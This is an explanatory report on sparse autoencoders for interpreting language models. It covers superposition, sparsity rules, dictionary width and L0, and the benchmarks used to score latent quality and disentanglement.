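# Capacity limits and feature disentanglement in sparse autoencoders

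## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what limits its capacity?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a long list of numbers that people can't easily interpret and approximately rebuilds it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned collection of thousands or millions. If training goes well, each direction stands for one concept that a person can recognise, and the sum describes what the larger network was representing at that moment. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour.

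The number of directions a sparse autoencoder can learn and the number it can combine in any one sum limit what it can express. Researchers choose both numbers without knowing how many concepts the larger network represents, and the choice affects which directions the autoencoder learns.

### Features, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation vector. $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still widely studied, and several thousand in larger models. Most of the experiments use vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

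The simplest way to read such a vector would be one number at a time. This sometimes works in image networks, because some neurons (single units, each with its own number) respond to only one thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where one neuron may fire on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the residual stream to carry meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behavior.

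An alternative is to look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the distance along this direction gives the concept's strength. A concept that the network represents in this way is a feature. When several features are present at once, their directions add up:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i m_i \mathbf{f}_i$$

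Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $m_i$ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an example. Its activation vector might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". With invented strengths, the sum could be $4.0\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{country}} + 2.5\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{North America}} + 1.5\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{starts with C}} + 0.9\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{noun}}$. Every other feature has a strength of zero.

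*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is well supported. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activation vectors, and adding a concept's direction to a vector often shifts the model's output as expected. The strong version, that all concepts are directions, has counterexamples. For instance, days of the week and months appear to lie on circles in two-dimensional planes. A sparse autoencoder can only represent features as straight directions, so it fits curved features poorly.

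A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably distinguishes far more concepts than its few thousand dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents features as directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $d$, so a network can store many more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is strongly active, every feature whose direction overlaps with its own appears faintly active too.

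*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in very small networks. One network was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

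*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller case to show why rarity matters. A single number, $f_1 - f_2$, stores two on-or-off features. It is positive when only feature 1 is present and negative when only feature 2 is, so a pair of ReLUs can read off both features except when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently with probability $p$, this readout explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 99% at $p = 0.01$ but only 75% at $p = 0.2$. A purely linear readout explains at most half, however rare the features are.

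Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features are stored at right angles in two neurons and then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are still at right angles. Neurons can also be a better unit of analysis than early work assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. Most studies of superposition also assume that features occur independently, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, but concepts in real text are correlated. For example, "country" and "North America" appear together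 far more often than they would by chance.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activation vectors are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to work out the directions from a large sample of the vectors. Neuroscientists studied the same kind of problem in the 1990s, as did signal-processing researchers. The neuroscientists broke photographs of natural scenes into sparse sums of learned patterns and found that the patterns resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ strongest hidden units on each input. They found that a very small $k$ gave features too global to pick out the parts of an image. Work on language models grew quickly in 2023, when a team at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied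 the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied it to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list that consists mostly of zeros, and the decoder turns this list back into an activation vector. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso:

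$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The input $\mathbf{x}$ has $d$ numbers and the hidden list $\mathbf{a}$ has $h$, where $h$ is usually several times larger than $d$. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and row $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ (size $h \times d$) is the encoder direction of latent $i$. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from the input, takes the dot product of the result with each encoder direction, and adds a second learned offset, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$. This gives each latent's pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. A latent is active, or fires, if its value is still nonzero after this step.

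Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ (size $d \times h$) is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder directions form the dictionary, and their number $h$ is its width.

Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas this encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Its defenders argue that the language model's own layers can read features only with similarly simple operations, so the model could make little use of a code that takes an iterative solver to find. Shi and colleagues note that the people who made this argument did not test it.

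Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss, averaged over many millions of tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_s S + \lambda_p P$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The term $S$ penalises activity among the latents, and some designs omit it. The term $P$ is meant to revive latents that have stopped firing. The coefficients $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_p$ weight the two penalties relative to the error. The loss has no term for concepts or meaning, and training uses no human labels.

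In this report, a feature is a concept that the language model represents, whether or not anyone has found it. A latent is a hidden unit of the autoencoder, and it may or may not match a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both; Templeton and colleagues, for example, call their hidden units features.

A latent is disentangled, or monosemantic, if it tracks one feature and its decoder direction points along that feature's direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ alone. A latent with the direction $\mathbf{f}_{\text{country}} + 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{North America}}$ would not be disentangled. It would look like a country latent to anyone reading the texts on which it fires, but it would add some of the North America direction to the rebuilt vector for "Japan".

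### Four ways to set sparsity

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Designs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low, and most of the experiments use one of four rules. The example below compares these rules on two input tokens, "Canada" and "table", using a dictionary of five latents for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and "French poetry". The pre-activations and settings are invented, and the settings give every rule an average of two active latents per token.

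| Rule | Activations on "Canada" | Activations on "table" | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-activations) | 4.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.9, −0.8 | 0.6, 0.2, −0.4, 1.2, −1.1 | |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, $\lambda_s = 2$ | 3.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0 | 3 and 1 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 4.0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 1.2, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | 4.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.2, 0 | 3 and 1 |
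| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.0, 2.5, 0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.2, 0 | 3 and 1 |

The earliest language-model work used a plain ReLU for $\sigma$ and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all activations. A ReLU alone would leave four latents active on "Canada" and three on "table", including a faint, false "country" on "table". The penalty grows with every activation, so training pushes all activations down until the faint ones reach zero. In the simplest case, with unit-length decoder directions at right angles, the loss is lowest when each activation falls by $\lambda_s/2$, here by 1. This removes the false "country", but it also cuts the true one on "Canada" from 4.0 to 3.0. Gao and colleagues describe this shrinkage as a built-in bias of the L1 penalty. Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction would also reduce the penalty, without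 changing the output. To prevent this, designers fix the length of the decoder directions at one or, as Templeton and colleagues did, multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction inside the penalty.

TopK, the rule used in the 2013 k-sparse autoencoder, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, does not shrink the values it keeps, and lets the user set L0 directly. Its weakness is that it keeps $k$ latents active even when fewer features are present. In the "table" column, $k$ is two, so "country" fires at 0.6.

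Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of active latents vary between inputs. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations in the whole batch. In the example, it keeps the four largest of ten, three on "Canada" and one on "table". An input's code therefore depends on the other inputs in its batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with one fixed threshold, which they estimate from the smallest surviving activations over many batches. On GPT-2 small, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token, and reconstruction was better than with TopK at the same average count.

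JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. In the example, "noun" fires at 0.9 while "starts with C" stays off at 1.5, which neither TopK nor BatchTopK could produce from the same numbers. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined this rule with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. Raising a threshold slightly turns a latent off on a few inputs, which lowers the penalty by $\lambda_s$ for each of them but adds some reconstruction error. Training moves the threshold towards the point where these two effects balance. Because the count jumps from one to zero, it has no slope for training to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold. The user controls L0 only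 indirectly, by setting $\lambda_s$, checking the resulting L0, and trying another value if it is wrong.

### Width and L0

Width limits how many distinct directions the dictionary contains, and so how many features could each have their own latent. L0 limits how many of those latents can be active on one input.

Researchers can set width and L0 independently. Width is the size of the two matrices, which the designer fixes before training. L0 depends on $\sigma$ and the sparsity penalty, which work the same way for a dictionary of any size. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, compared widths from 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 small with $k$ fixed at 32, and then values of $k$ from 16 to 64 with the width fixed at 12,288. In the GPT-4 experiments of Gao and colleagues, extra width reduced the reconstruction error faster when $k$ was larger, so the effect of changing one setting depends on the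 other.

The number of features, which the width should match, and the average number active at once (the true L0), which $k$ should match, are also independent. In a synthetic data set from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, each of five features is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is two. An autoencoder with five latents and $k = 1$ has a latent for every feature but cannot fire enough of them. One with three latents and $k = 2$ can fire enough on an average input, but some features must share a latent or have none. Nobody knows the number of features or the true L0 for a real language model. As Shi and colleagues point out, the width is a chosen setting, not an estimate of how many features the model has.

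Reconstruction error is not enough to choose $k$ and the dictionary width, because it can reach zero at two extremes where the latents would reveal nothing about the model's concepts. As $k$ approaches $d$, almost any dictionary can reconstruct the input, since $d$ directions in general position span the whole space. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ would also reconstruct perfectly, by assigning a separate latent to every possible activation vector.

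A sparse autoencoder often has fewer working latents than its nominal width, because some latents stop firing during training and a latent that never fires gets no signal that could bring it back. Researchers commonly call a latent dead if it has not fired on the last ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Of these latents, 2%, 35% and 65% respectively were dead, which leaves roughly 12 million working latents in the largest dictionary. All three dictionaries had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

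Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by initializing each encoder direction as a copy of the matching decoder direction and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This loss is one form of the term $P$. JumpReLU designs can use another form, which raises the pre-activation of each dead latent towards its threshold.

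### Why sparsity should separate meanings

Researchers hope that sparsity will give each latent a single meaning, although no term in the loss requires this. If only a few latents can fire, each should have to represent one complete meaning, because latents that mix meanings would need extra latents to cancel the unwanted parts.

Suppose two features, "in French" and "about cooking", occur independently and at equal strength, each on a tenth of all tokens. A dictionary with one latent for each feature uses an average of 0.20 latents per token. Another dictionary could have latents for French plus cooking, French minus cooking, and cooking minus French. It reconstructs every input equally well, but a token with only one of the features, such as one in a French text about politics, needs two latents at half strength, which raises the average to 0.37. A penalty on the number of active latents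 therefore favours the dictionary with one latent per feature.

This result depends on the assumptions. If the two features appeared together more often than apart, the dictionary of mixtures would have the lower count. Even with independent features, a dictionary with latents for French, for cooking and for French cooking needs 0.19 latents per token, slightly fewer than the pure pair. That saving is one source of feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate because a more specific latent already includes its direction. Training for sparsity favors descriptions that use few latents, and these can include latents with more than one meaning. The following sections examine how closely sparsity and single-meaning latents go together when width or L0 is too small or too large, in theory, on synthetic data and in real language models.

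## How is the quality of a learned feature measured?

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model, so researchers cannot check a latent against the feature it should match. Instead, they measure quality indirectly, by comparing reconstructed activation vectors with the originals or by testing latents on concepts that people have labelled. They can compare latents with features directly only in synthetic data, where they chose the features.

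### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

The simplest measure is explained variance, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define in a form equivalent to

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation vector. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the autoencoder does no better than this guess.

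Explained variance gives most weight to the directions along which activation vectors vary most, and the language model may depend heavily on others. A second score, loss recovered, measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. Researchers run the model with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$ and record the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. They compare this loss, $H^*$, with the loss of the unaltered model, $H_{\text{orig}}$, and the loss when zeros replace the activation vector, $H_0$:

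$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

For example, if the loss is 2.5 for the unaltered model, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 12.5 with zeros, the score is 0.98. Zeros raise the loss so much that the score stays close to 1 even when the reconstruction makes the model's predictions noticeably worse.

Both scores usually rise with L0, because more active latents can rebuild more of the vector. Researchers therefore train each design at several values of L0, plot reconstruction against sparsity, and judge the design with the higher curve to be better. This plot has been the main evidence for most new designs, though in *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) consider a good curve necessary but not sufficient. In the French and cooking example from the previous section, the dictionary with the extra latent for French cooking would do better on this plot,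 because it rebuilds the vectors equally well with slightly fewer active latents, even though the extra latent mixes two features.

### Predicting labelled concepts

SAEBench is a suite of eight measures for comparing autoencoders on more than reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to over 200 autoencoders that they trained on two open language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The autoencoders covered seven designs and had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The eight measures are loss recovered, sparse probing, automated interpretation, RAVEL, Spurious Correlation Removal, Targeted Probe Perturbation, feature absorption and unlearning. The unlearning test suppresses latents that fire on dangerous biology and checks whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight scores, because their scales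 and noise levels differ and any weighting would be arbitrary. Later sections cover more specialised measures of absorption, hedging and a badly chosen L0.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as "written in French". The procedure runs French and non-French texts through the language model and the encoder, then averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each text. It ranks the latents by how much their mean activation differs between the two groups. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, is then trained to recognise French from only the top one, two or five latents, and the score is its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in European Parliament proceedings, programming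 languages on GitHub, and news topics.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five, on a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. The gap suggests that many of these concepts have no single latent. The autoencoder may not be at fault, since the language model may not represent "nurse" or "business news" as one feature either.

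The larger variant, sae-probes, comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks include deciding whether a headline made the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used the latents on the last token of each text, without averaging over tokens, and chose the strength of an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights by cross-validation, testing each setting on held-out parts of the training data. Their main score was the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. SAEBench added the variant after its original publication and also reports accuracy.

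Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents are better inputs for a classifier than the raw activation vector. For each of 113 datasets, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then repeated the selection with latent-based classifiers added to the options. The latent-based classifiers were picked for 14 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. A high probing score shows that a few latents carry a concept, but a classifier on the raw vector may detect it just as well.

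Neither version of the test uses the decoder. The earlier latent with the direction $\mathbf{f}_{\text{country}} + 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{North America}}$ would score perfectly on "country" if it fired exactly when the country feature was present, despite the unwanted component. The classifier also learns its own threshold, so, as Chanin notes, firing weakly on texts where a latent should not fire at all doesn't lower its score. The tests cover only concepts for which someone has labelled examples, and these involve a tiny share of the latents in a large dictionary.

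### Describing latents in words

Automated interpretation needs no labelled concepts, so it can score any latent that fires. One language model, the explainer, reads passages in which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. Another, the scorer, uses only that description to predict where the latent will fire in new passages. OpenAI researchers introduced this method for neurons in 2023. In their version, known as simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

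Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions that take less compute. In detection, the scorer judges whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it. The two scores can differ. For example, suppose a latent fires on "party" only in contracts, but its description mentions only the word. The scorer can do well on fuzzing, where the word is enough to identify the token, and worse on detection, where it will also predict that the latent fires on birthday invitations.

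SAEBench uses a form of detection on 1,000 randomly chosen latents that are not dead. For each latent, the scorer judges whether each of 14 passages activates it. Two passages contain the latent's strongest activations, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct answers. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a scorer that always answered "no" would get 10 out of 14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

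Random passages also make it easy for an overly broad description to pass. The description "French text" could get a perfect score for a latent that fires only on French recipes, because hardly any of the random passages will be in French. Even an accurate description would not show that the latent is disentangled. "French recipes" is a clear description, but the language model may represent such a text with separate features for French and cooking.

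Some latents are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description of its inputs. Its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring, which compares texts the model generates with and without a change to the latent. The score is high if the texts generated with the change raise the probability that the scorer assigns to the description. All these methods depend on which texts and examples the researchers sample. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that such choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

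### Changing one concept and leaving others alone

Besides the unlearning test, three SAEBench measures change the latents and observe the result: RAVEL, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an interpretability method can change one attribute of a person, place or thing without changing its other attributes. Suppose a language model correctly completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". SAEBench's version encodes the activation vectors for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the latents for "country" from Tokyo to Paris, then decodes the result and puts it back into the model. The model should now complete the first prompt with "Japan" but still complete the second with "French".

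The cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes as intended. The isolation score is the share on which another attribute stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes. RAVEL reports their mean:

$$\text{disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

An edit that changed nothing would have a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, giving an overall score of 0.5. A perfect score may be impossible because the language model itself may not represent two attributes separately. Karvonen and colleagues obtained 0.87 with a supervised method that they used as an upper reference point.

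SAEBench chooses the latents for each attribute by training a mask on 7,000 examples about cities and Nobel laureates. A good score does not prove that the chosen latents contain the whole concept, because changing a few important latents can change the model's answer even if many others also carry some of the concept.

To test for this, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, set latents to zero. A concept disappears completely only if the procedure removes every latent that carries it. Their first measure, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased classifier. They train it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it can rely on gender as well as profession. They then look for the latents most closely associated with gender. For latent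 $i$, the attribution score is

$$(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})\,(\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-})$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $\mathbf{p}$ is the weight vector of a separate gender classifier, and the second bracket is the difference in the latent's mean activation between the two genders. After setting the $N$ latents with the largest scores to zero, they test the biased classifier on biographies in which both professions include men and women:

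$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these were 0.65, 0.77 and 0.95, the removal would have closed 40% of the gap. Blended latents reduce the score because removing a gender latent that also contains part of the "nurse" direction damages the classifier's ability to distinguish professions, which the removal should improve.

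SCR needs texts with two labels that can be correlated. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs only one label per text, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist or filmmaker. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier for each class, find the $N$ latents that contribute most to it and set them to zero. If $D_{ij}$ is the fall in the accuracy of classifier $j$ after the removal of the latents for class $i$, then

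$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

Suppose removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 0.20 and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 0.03. The dentist class then contributes the difference, 0.17. A value near zero is harder to interpret, because the removal may have damaged every classifier equally or hardly affected any of them.

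SCR and TPP scores also depend on $N$, the number of latents removed, which SAEBench varies from 5 to 500. If a dictionary divides gender among 40 latents, removing 20 will leave much of the concept in place, even if each latent is free of other concepts. Chanin advises against using either score, based on repeated runs and synthetic data.

Chanin also tested which scores depend on the decoder by shuffling the decoder directions of a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. Every latent still fired exactly as before, but each added another latent's direction to the reconstructed vector instead of its own. The scores below come from a reduced version of the tests.

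| Measure | Original decoder | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The probing and interpretation scores hardly changed, so an autoencoder can do well on them even with a useless decoder. The RAVEL score fell below 0.5, the score for an edit with no effect, presumably because the scrambled reconstruction also changed attributes that should have stayed the same.

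### Comparing latents with known features

On synthetic data, researchers choose the feature directions and decide when each feature is present, so they can check the decoder and the encoder separately. For the decoder, the usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Despite its name, the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use averages cosine similarities, which are 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

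$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(h, F)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \lvert \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{f}_i \rvert$$

There are $h$ latents and $F$ features, each with a direction of length one. The matching $M$ pairs each latent with at most one feature, and each feature with at most one latent, to maximize total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds $M$.

Take three features at right angles: "country", "North America" and "noun". Latents 2 and 3 each match one feature exactly, while latent 1 is the blend $0.8\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{country}} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{North America}}$. The similarities are:

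| | Country | North America | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best matching follows the diagonal, and the MCC is $(0.8 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.93$.

If we swap the weights in latent 1, so that it is 0.6 "country" and 0.8 "North America", its closest feature becomes "North America", which latent 2 already represents. The average of each latent's highest similarity would still be 0.93, although no latent now points mainly towards "country". One-to-one matching has to pair latent 1 with "country", so the MCC falls to $(0.6 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.87$.

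Feature uniqueness measures this duplication. It is the number of distinct features among the latents' closest features, divided by the number of latents. It is 3/3 for the original blend and 2/3 with the swapped weights. The score therefore drops when two latents share a closest feature, but not when a latent blends several features and its largest component is still the right one.

Milder blends have little effect on the MCC. If latent 1 had the direction $\mathbf{f}_{\text{country}} + 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{North America}}$, its similarity to "country" would be 0.96 and the MCC would be 0.99. Missing features may not lower the MCC either. When there are fewer latents than features, the average covers only the matched pairs, so a dictionary of 4,096 latents can score 1 on data with 16,384 features. The MCC also doesn't measure when the latents fire. Shuffling the decoder would leave it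 unchanged, because the set of directions would be the same.

For the encoder, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

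Suppose the feature "country" is present on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 120, of which 90 contain the feature. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100 = 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. Recall would fall if the latent did not fire on "Canada" because a more specific latent fired instead, and precision would fall if it fired weakly on "table". Any activation above zero counts as firing, so F1 does not depend on whether the activation has the right strength.

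### Separate effects on the model's output

This report calls a latent disentangled if it tracks one feature and adds only that feature's direction. People who steer a language model by raising a latent to bring more of a concept into its output also hope that other concepts in the output will stay the same, which this definition does not require. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether good prediction scores indicate that the other concepts will stay the same.

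Some of their scores come from older work on disentangled representations, much of which used variational autoencoders. These networks compress data such as images into a short list of numbers, and researchers hoped that each number would capture one factor, such as an object's size or position. In 2018 Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed three scores for cases in which the factors are known. Informativeness is high if the numbers together predict each factor accurately. Completeness is high if each factor depends on only one number, and disentanglement is high if each number helps to predict only one factor. For a latent $i$ whose importance is divided among the concepts in shares $p_{ij}$, the disentanglement score is

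$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

If the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts, the score is 1 when the latent matters for only one concept and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. The score was better suited to artificial images, where the researchers knew every factor. In a language model, a latent can mix a labelled concept with an unlabelled one and still score 1.

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). This let them control how often two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together. They trained several autoencoder designs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Informativeness was high. Disentanglement was also high, because most latents were useful for only one of the four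 concepts, but completeness was low, because each concept was spread over many latents. For most designs, giving a classifier more than about ten latents made little difference. Their MCC correlates activations with concept labels and allows two concepts to share a latent, so it is not comparable with the score in the previous example.

They then steered the models. For each value of each concept, such as "science" or "past tense", they took the latent that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A classifier at the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. If $E_{ij}$ is the size of the change in value $j$ when they steer the latent for value $i$, their two scores are

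$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{E_{ii}}{\sum_j E_{ij}} \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{E_{ii}}{\sum_j E_{ji}}$$

Selectivity is high if a latent affects little besides its own concept, and independence is high if other latents have little effect on that concept. The sums leave out all values of the same concept, because making a text more scientific should make it less like news. A score of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all unintended effects combined.

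Across three designs, both models, and weak or strong correlation in the training data, mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 and mean independence from 0.23 to 0.76. Because each sum contains seven to nine effects, a score of 0.5 means that the average side effect is only about a quarter of the intended one. That is still substantial for latents that had each seemed to represent one concept.

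Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the effects of two latents are disjoint, meaning that they do not interact. If they are, steering both at once changes the log-odds by the sum of the two separate changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{both}} = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$$

Suppose that steering the science latent raises the log-odds of science by 2.0 and of positive sentiment by 0.6, while steering the sentiment latent raises them by 0.5 and 1.8. If steering both raises them by 2.5 and 2.4, the effects are perfectly disjoint because they add exactly. They are not independent, however, because each latent changes the other's concept. The latents in the experiments were not selective either, yet the sums of their separate effects predicted the joint effects almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 or more for every design. Showing that two latents do not interact therefore does not show that they can be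 used to control two concepts separately.

The choice of latent does not seem to explain the result. A latent that detects a concept in the input may not control it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with latents chosen for their influence on the final classifier. The effects were larger, and selectivity was slightly lower. But side effects could occur even if a latent's decoder direction is not a blend. The later layers of the language model may connect scientific language with a particular tone, and five times the highest normal activation is a strong intervention. Selectivity and independence depend on the language model as well as the autoencoder, so a latent that matches one feature exactly could still score poorly on both.

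## How much can a code with few active latents represent?

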